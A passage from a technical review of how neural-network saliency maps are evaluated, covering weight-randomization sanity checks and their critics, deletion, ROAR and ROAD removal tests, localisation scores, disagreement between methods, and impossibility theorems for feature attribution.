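The other test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on random labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained the second network until it gave more than 95% of these images their assigned label. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

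Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network, and Grad-CAM maps were more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

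### Why the image shows through

A linear model with the score w·x shows the effect of multiplying by the input. Its gradient is w everywhere, so integrated gradients give w(x − x′), where x′ is the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues report half this value because they put an extra α inside the integral. This error doesn't affect their argument, because halving every value leaves the picture unchanged.

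Replacing the weights w with random numbers turns the gradient map into noise, but it turns the integrated gradients map into noise multiplied by x − x′, the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is zero at every black pixel, so the map is zero there too. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the noise appears only on the digit, which therefore stays visible whatever the weights are.

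Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this effect by leaving out the factor x − x′, which roughly halved the SSIM on an Inception network with randomized weights. In the language model BERT, the maps changed completely both with and without the factor. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software sums the contributions over the list, so positive and negative values largely cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor.

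The same factor can affect tables, although a bar chart has no outline to recognise. Suppose a row's value in one column is three standard deviations from that column's average, and its value in another column is only 0.1 standard deviations from average. In a linear model with random weights on standardised columns, the second column contributes more only if its weight is more than 30 times as large. Unusual values therefore tend to rank near the top even when the model has learned nothing.

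Convolution can also make a map resemble the image, even when the map isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's slope is the sum of the filter weights that multiply it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the slopes are equal. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the slopes change too.

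A single row of pixels can illustrate this. Suppose the filter computes 2x_i − x_(i+1), twice a pixel's value minus the next pixel's value. Each pixel then has a weight of 2 in the output at its own position and −1 in the output at the position before it. The row has the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and the table shows its four middle pixels.

| | 2nd pixel | 3rd pixel | 4th pixel | 5th pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
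| Value | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter result | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU active | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slope of the score | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The slope is 1 in both uniform areas but different on either side of the edge, even though the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers. But in their tests, the plain gradients of deep networks did change with the weights, so this mechanism can't be the whole explanation in those networks. Guided backpropagation maps still resemble the input image for another reason, which Nie and colleagues proved for random networks.

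An edge detector is a fixed program that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output for ImageNet photographs closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the two guided methods produced much the same maps as before. Edges often lie on the object people consider important, so a viewer can easily mistake a map of edges for evidence of what the network learned.

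### The argument against insensitive maps

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion about guided backpropagation rests on two premises:

1. A map can help someone debug a model only if it changes when the model changes.
2. Guided backpropagation maps don't change when random weights replace the learned ones.

It follows that guided backpropagation can't help with debugging. The critics accept the general idea behind the first premise, since a map that is the same for a working network and a broken one can't help tell them apart. They dispute whether the second premise holds for particular methods and for other kinds of images, and how much change the first premise requires.

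### Signs and shared zeros

The second premise is doubtful for integrated gradients. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the full study, reported that maps from random and trained networks were similar. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result for integrated gradients on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis.

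One choice was to include the black pixels, which can inflate the rank correlation between maps. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline these pixels score zero for every network. Suppose eight of an image's ten pixels are black. If two maps rank the other two pixels in opposite orders, they disagree about every pixel that could differ, but their rank correlation is still about 0.98.

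When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the two maps' absolute values dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. It didn't reach zero because both maps were still multiplied by the input. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424.

The other choice was to discard the signs. Keeping them reduced the correlation to zero, even with the black pixels included. When positive and negative values were drawn separately, the trained network's maps marked whole strokes of a digit, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed.

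Sundararajan and Taly add that scaling each map to its own range also hides changes in the total of the contributions. This total, which equals the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, approached zero as the weights became random. The result is less informative because the random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes scores near zero likely. Larger random weights could have given larger totals.

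The full study reports correlations both with and without signs, so the two groups largely agree about the numbers. For integrated gradients, the second premise is false for the signed values but roughly true for a picture that shows only absolute values. A program that reads the signed values can tell a trained network from a random one, but a person looking at that picture may not. Sundararajan and Taly concede that researchers need to study how viewers interpret such differences.

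### Photographs with one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question whether the images in the tests were suitable. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit. A network with random weights may also respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can then look similar even if the method depends on the weights. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the middle, which could cause the same problem.

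The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which training should change what the map highlights, and tested guided backpropagation and plain gradients on them.

In one task, a network learned to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. Guided backpropagation maps of whole digits clearly differed between the trained network and the random one. In another task, some digit images had an added rectangle or empty circle, and others were unchanged. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Each reached 99% accuracy, and its maps marked the object relevant to its task.

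They also placed pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one picture in each pair, here the espresso, determined the label. The maps marked both pictures for an untrained ResNet-18 and for one trained on ImageNet but not on this task. After training on the pairs, the network reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps marked only the espresso. Plain gradients gave the same result.

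These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. But on ordinary photographs its maps still barely change with them, so it remains unsuitable for debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The result also fits the explanation that guided backpropagation recovers whatever the convolutional layers let through, since training on the pairs favors layers that suppress the baboon. A guided map can then show that the network doesn't use the baboon, but the experiment doesn't test whether the map would change for a different class.

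### How much should a map change?

Adebayo and colleagues' tests might seem to rank methods, with the best one changing most. Binder and colleagues show why this is a mistake. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5 and C is negligible, so the factor is 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each map leaves the covariance unchanged but doubles the variances, and the factor falls to 0.25. The method now appears twice as sensitive to the weights, although its maps have only become noisier.

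Binder and colleagues prove that, if covariance can't be negative, expected SSIM is lowest for maps with zero covariance. Pure noise therefore gets the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could partly explain why these gradients do well.

They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same while some learned layers remain. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should get a value near zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers tend to keep a strong influence.

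Suppose a randomized unit, with new weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, receives signals from two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total is larger only about 3% of the time. Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, preserve even more of the original signal because it can bypass the randomized layer. In a ResNet-34, randomizing one layer left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful saliency map should also have stayed similar.

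This is a good objection to ranking methods by how early their maps change in the cascade. It is weaker against the result for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even when every layer was random, leaving no learned lower layers to preserve anything.

Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, blurring the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. A method can therefore do badly under randomization and still find patches that affect the prediction. But blurring mainly removes edges and texture, and guided backpropagation marks edges, so the test may favour it. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much of guided backpropagation's advantage comes from edges.

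Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use weight randomization only to check whether a map responds to the model's weights at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make the test more reliable. They randomized the layers from the input upwards, instead of from the output down as usual, so that no trained lower layers could pass on their activations. Randomizing one layer at either end reduced the accuracy of ImageNet networks to chance, but the maps changed faster when randomization started at the input. This included maps from guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order.

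Their "smooth" test reduces noise by averaging a method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomized networks. Averaging raised the SSIM most for gradient methods, so some of those methods' apparent sensitivity had come from noise. The gaps between methods shrank only a little, with the largest falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

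Their "efficient" test compares the entropy of the two maps instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of values in bin i. The result is (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained, the relative increase in entropy once every weight is random. If 90% of a trained network's values are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is about 0.33. If the random network's values are spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is about 1.39, more than four times as high.

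The test measures whether randomizing the weights makes the map more disordered, based on the idea that a random network's output is less orderly, so its map should be too. This is only one way a map can depend on the weights. Entropy ignores where the values are, so if randomization moved a bright area from a dog to a cat without changing its values, the result would be zero.

The ranking of the methods depended on the test. The efficient test placed guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which reverses Adebayo and colleagues' result. Hedström and colleagues also included random numbers as a control. These scored worse in the efficient test than in the original, as they should, but in some settings they still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε-rule of LRP.

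They judged the tests by measuring how consistent the results were after small disturbances and how well the tests detected large ones. In all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, one of the new versions was more reliable than the original, though often by less than the variation between runs. The highest reliability score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

Every method's maps changed to some extent after randomization, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that guided backpropagation fails because its maps looked the same. The two groups used different networks and randomized the layers in different orders, and they had no common threshold for how much change is enough.

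### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized the weights of three detectors and rated how much their saliency maps changed, using visual criteria such as whether the maps still looked like edges. Higher ratings mean the maps are more sensitive to the weights.

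| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad to either method didn't change its rating. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. For example, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation is identical to the plain gradient.

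In Faster R-CNN, the randomized maps had a checkerboard pattern that moved across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the pattern's texture was similar. High SSIM therefore doesn't always mean that two maps mark the same places. The ratings come from only 15 detections, so they support the general warning better than the exact ranking of the detectors.

### Vision transformers

Attention rollout doesn't use the final classifier, so randomizing only that classifier leaves the map unchanged, even though the predictions become meaningless. Randomization can change the map only if it reaches the attention layers or the layers below them.

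*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its maps deteriorated badly when random weights replaced those in the attention layers of DeiT-small. Jeanneret and colleagues randomized a transformer they had designed to be easier to explain, and found low similarity between the maps from before and after. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), randomizing the output layers and fine-tuned blocks of two bird-identification transformers destroyed both the explanations and the accuracy. These papers mainly test their own methods, so they provide little evidence about how the usual methods compare.

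Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, ran 168 weight-randomization checks on small transformers for medical images, alongside several other kinds of test, and treated no single measure as decisive. Cosine similarity alone, for example, can be misleading because it is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and nearly equal. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank their patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99.

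In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied two vision transformers and nine convolutional networks. Pretraining made the saliency maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently make them match the areas that people had outlined.

No broad comparison of methods on transformers has filled this gap. *Does Explainability Transfer?* covers 13 methods and eight networks, but none of its measures involves randomized weights. It found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers, so Adebayo and colleagues' results may not either.

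Recent papers also differ in how they measure change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from its SplitLRP method had an SSIM of about 0.45 to 0.56, which suggests a considerable change, but the other measures showed almost none. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues' finding that parts of the image and its activations survive randomization. These surviving parts also affect rank and HOG correlations, so leaving out SSIM doesn't solve the problem.

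### What a pass and a fail establish

Passing the tests shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, but the dependence may be useless. A program could use the weights as the starting value for a random-number generator and draw the results as a map. Any change in the weights would then produce a completely different map, so the program would pass while explaining nothing. Plain gradients also pass, yet in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST images they marked a block that the network didn't need. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

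A failed test is most informative when every weight is random and the comparison uses the same kind of picture the user will see. Such a failure means that, for this type of network and image, the picture can't show whether the network has learned anything. The marked area may still be the right one, as it would be for a digit on an empty background, but the map is no evidence of that. For the bone X-ray, a doctor would have seen nearly the same outlines from an untrained network.

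A failure after only some layers have been randomized is weaker evidence, because the remaining layers may still respond to the same parts of the image. A failure based on absolute values may also disappear when the signs are restored. Neither kind of failure necessarily carries over to another network or task, as the espresso images and the object detectors show. Users can test their own model by making a copy with random weights and comparing its map with the original. This takes no training and, for a gradient method, only one more backward pass per image.

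## Faithfulness: do the marked inputs drive the prediction?

A saliency map is faithful if its values match the features' effects on the model's output. This is a stricter requirement than sensitivity to the model's weights, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still mark the wrong pixels. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which only requires that the map look right to a person. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map marks the grass, and many viewers will think the map is wrong. They would find a map that marks the cow more plausible, even though it misdescribes the classifier.

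In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) measure the two properties separately. They warn that an unfaithful map can make people trust a model too much, because the map may mark sensible features while the model uses noise or an irrelevant cue.

### Overlap with the object

Localisation scores compare a map with a box or outline that people drew around the object. In the pointing game, a map gets a hit if its highest value lies inside the box. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) uses several measures, including the background fraction, which is the share of the map's total that lies outside the outline. If the map's values add up to 10 and those inside the outline add up to 7, the background fraction is 0.3. A third measure takes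 the brightest part of the map and divides its overlap with the object by the total area the two cover together.

All three measure plausibility, and they are evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses the object and nothing else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier partly relies on the road, a map that marks the road is right, but a localisation score counts it as an error.

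This may have happened with the brain tumours that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues studied. Their maps concentrated on meningiomas 4.20 times as strongly as expected by chance, but on gliomas only 1.73 times, although the two kinds of tumour are similar in size. They point out that meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the tissue and cause swelling around them. If the classifier uses the swelling, its map should extend beyond the tumour's outline. Covering the swelling and measuring the change in the classifier's score would test this explanation.

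Localisation scores can also rank the same methods differently. On photographs in which the objects filled 44% of the image on average, HiResCAM placed 73.0% of its total saliency on the object, against 64.5% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM++ had the better overlap, 42.8% against 34.8%, because a spread-out map covers more of a large box.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a study of chest X-rays by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse at localisation than radiologists. The localisation scores can't show whether the maps were unfaithful or the network used different parts of the X-ray than the radiologists did.

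### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests need no outlines. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Replace the first batch with a constant, run the model and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue until none of the original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

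A faithful map should make the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. Suppose an image of a dog consists of four equal patches, showing the head, the body, grass and sky. One map ranks them in that order and another in reverse.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first, then body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sky first, then grass, body, head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

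The area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For the first map this gives 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30, and for the second 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.20) = 0.575.

The insertion test starts from an image with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. If both tests use the same replacement, this produces the same images as deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first, but in reverse order. For the first map, these are the images in the table's second row, read from right to left, and the area is 0.575. A map scores well on insertion if its highest-ranked pixels are sufficient for the prediction, and on deletion if they are necessary for it.

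Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels by saliency value. A map that gives four pixels the values 100, 2, 1 and 0 gets the same result as one that gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, so neither test can check whether the contributions have the right size.

### Grading removal by removal

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. But the deletion test favours RISE, because it sets pixels to zero and RISE makes its maps by dimming pixels towards zero. RISE also had the largest insertion area, 0.727 against 0.694 for LIME. This is somewhat better evidence, because the insertion test started from a blurred image and RISE doesn't blur.

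Taken to its limit, the circularity makes the deletion test meaningless. A program could try every order of removal and keep the one with the smallest area under the deletion curve. No map could score better, even if that order exploited flaws in the classifier, as Fong and Vedaldi's unrestricted masks did. A gradient map that scores badly on deletion may still correctly describe how small changes to the input affect the prediction, since deletion is a large change.

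Someone also has to choose the replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant for deletion and blur for insertion, and the blur raised every method's result.

For some images, no constant replacement value is neutral. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds floods in satellite radar images. Calm water looks dark in these images, so a dark patch can add evidence of a flood instead of removing it. They compared five replacements and several patch shapes, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other.

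They also describe a proposal by Bluecher and colleagues to rate replacements by how confident the model remains in the original class, on the grounds that strange images lower confidence. But a replacement that leaves the evidence in place would also rate well, so this can't be the only criterion.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose just because altered images look unlike its training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

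Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network before measuring accuracy. They made a map for every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch for each setting. If the maps marked the important pixels, the new networks should be inaccurate.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on three datasets and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but its squared variant did far better than random, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies.

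The well-known result that these methods are no better than random depends partly on how they rank negative values. The original rankings put pixels with large negative values at the bottom, so strong evidence against a class counted as the least important part of the image. Squaring the values mainly moves these pixels to the top. Squaring a single map, without any averaging, put all three basic methods slightly ahead of random.

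Hooker and colleagues concede a more basic objection, which is that the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a table has two identical columns, a and b, and the model is f = a. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to a. If a researcher deletes a and retrains, the new model uses b and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues reply that such redundancy becomes visible because accuracy drops sharply once every copy is gone. But the drop doesn't show which copy the original model used. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels hold information that the remaining pixels lack, which depends on the dataset as well as the model.

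### The shape of the hole

Retraining can also give a good map a bad result. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR replaces it with grey. The new network then learns the answer from the position of the grey area, so accuracy stays high even though the map marked the right pixels.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

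I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the image after replacement. The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can detect which pixels were replaced, as it usually can when they are all the same grey.

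The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network that received only the masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The leak raises accuracy, which lowers a map's score when the test removes the top-ranked pixels first and raises it when the test removes the bottom-ranked pixels first. Among four related methods, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients scored worst when the top pixels were removed first and best when the bottom pixels were. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.01.

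Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

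With this replacement and retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders rose to 0.61. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different one. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

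The new replacement also changed which methods ranked highest. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients came first in both orders, ahead of the squared and variance versions that had done so well in ROAR.

### Blurred maps get better results

Averaging neighbours fills in scattered missing pixels well but can't rebuild a large missing region, which favours maps that mark compact areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrate this preference in ROAR with two kinds of random mask on bird photographs. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when a random 50% of the pixels were removed, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. ROAR would therefore rank the rectangle far higher, even though neither mask used the model.

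They then blurred existing maps without using the model or the image. Blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, though some of the improvements were very small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing its own method's maps made them perform about as well as Grad-CAM's in ROAR.

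Song and colleagues prove that blurring a map can't add information about the model. Blurring might still make the map more accurate by averaging out noise, so an improvement after blurring doesn't by itself show that the test is faulty. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a fault because it contains no information to recover.

They make the same point with a small example that involves no blurring. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. One explanation marks whichever feature the model relies on, which may be the wrong one if the model is bad. Another follows a fixed rule that ignores the model and always marks the first feature. The fixed rule gets the better ROAR result on average, because removing the first feature always destroys the information about the label.

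### A test on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applies removal tests to a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Most of the dataset's 1,022 samples were used for training, and the tests used 116. The study covers seven saliency methods and four ways of removing a patch. Three of the removal methods replace the patch with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's attention calculations, so it needs no replacement value.

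The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better. Grad-SAM weights attention maps by the gradients of the class.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
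| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat random by only 0.009, and their 95% intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the small gap with black patches to the patches being far darker than anything in the test scans. The numbers fit this explanation, because a three-class model whose confidence is always one in three has an area of 0.333. Confidence may therefore have collapsed as soon as one patch turned black, regardless of which one.

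In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the replacement greatly changed how far the methods scored from random, but Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout took the top two places every time, and HiResCAM was always the weakest of the four methods in the table. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but these results support a narrower conclusion. They prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly, which is useful but doesn't prove that the test measures the right thing.

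Class-specific maps are also hard to compare fairly with plain attention maps, which don't depend on the class being explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475 (lower is better), worse than the 0.407 for plain last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from using a map specific to the class being explained.

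The classifier was only 57% accurate. A map can still faithfully show which inputs drive a weak model's predictions, but a better classifier might use different evidence, and that might change the ranking of methods. The study also covers only one dataset and one architecture.

### Planting the evidence

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data in which they know where the evidence is. Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST images are an example, and *XAI-Units* (2025) offers a benchmark of unit tests, which are small checks with known answers.

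Such a test can refute a general claim. Gradient maps marked the empty block in BlockMNIST, so a bright area in a gradient map doesn't always contain evidence. Success on a test is harder to generalise, because a method that finds a small digit or a coloured square may still fail on a texture that covers the whole image.

Planting evidence also controls what the label depends on, though not necessarily what the model uses. Suppose x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z determines the label and η is noise. On its own, x₂ is unrelated to the label, but the best model uses it to cancel the noise by computing x₁ − x₂ = z. A faithful explanation should therefore give x₂ credit, but a test that treats x₂ as irrelevant would count that as an error.

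Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on generated rows with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They fitted a linear model, then removed the other 12 features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to disappear. They conclude that a test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a common noise term, so the original model could predict better by using the 12 "uninformative" ones to cancel it. Accuracy probably fell quickly at least in part because the removed features were ones that model used.

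Planted evidence is therefore most useful when the researcher also checks which features the model uses, as Shah and colleagues did.

### When methods disagree

Most real models have no planted answer, and users often compare several methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

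Krishna and colleagues' simplest measure of agreement is the fraction of their top k features that two methods share. If two methods share three of their top five features, agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign. They applied these measures to six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

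The more recent *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a conflict between a plain gradient and KernelSHAP, for example, is unsurprising because the gradient measures sensitivity and KernelSHAP measures contribution. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, at the same level of detail and with the same baseline, before treating a conflict as a fault.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between attribution methods to how they fill in missing features and how they divide interaction effects among features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes this from disagreement between the explanations of models that make the same predictions.

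Agreement between maps is also weak evidence that they are faithful. Gradient times input and the ε-rule of LRP give identical maps in a ReLU network, so the second map adds no evidence. Faithfulness tests can't always settle a conflict between maps, because the tests also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes this for models that classify table rows. A user who has to choose between two maps can at least replace the features on which they differ, in two different ways, and see whether the model's score changes.

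## What a map allows one to infer about the model

A positive number in a map does not imply that raising the feature would raise the score, and a zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. People often draw these conclusions, but neither follows from the definition of a contribution, even when a method has calculated the contribution exactly.

### Two false readings

Suppose a model uses the amount of fertiliser x to predict the extra wheat a field will yield, with the score f(x) = 4x − x². The baseline is no fertiliser, where the score is 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its contribution to be f(x) − f(0).

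| Fertiliser | Contribution | Slope | Score now | Score with 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2.25 |

Fertiliser contributes 3 in the first two rows, but adding more raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. In the last row it contributes 0, yet a small change in the amount affects the score more than in the other two rows.

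These contributions correctly show that if the farmer used no fertiliser at all, the score would fall by 3 in the first two rows and stay the same in the last. The mistake is to use them to predict the effect of a different change.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2022) proves that this problem affects a class of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

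One can treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether increasing a feature by up to δ raises or lowers the score. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses the map's values to select one of the two answers. Its sensitivity is the probability that it returns "raises" when the score does rise, and its specificity is the probability that it returns "lowers" when the score does fall. Each is the lowest such probability across all the models the user considers possible, so a good test has to work for every one of them.

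A weighted coin that ignores the map and gives the answer "raises" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem states that every test based on the map satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no way of reading the map can beat such a coin in the worst case. It has four premises:

- The method is complete, so the contributions add up to the input's score minus the average score over the baseline.
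- The method is linear. The proof needs this only for models that add up separate functions of one feature each, where every feature must get the contribution that its own function would give it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in the same way near the input but differently further away. Networks of ReLUs qualify, because they can join straight pieces with different slopes. Linear models don't, because their slopes are the same everywhere.
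- At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

### Bending the model far from the input

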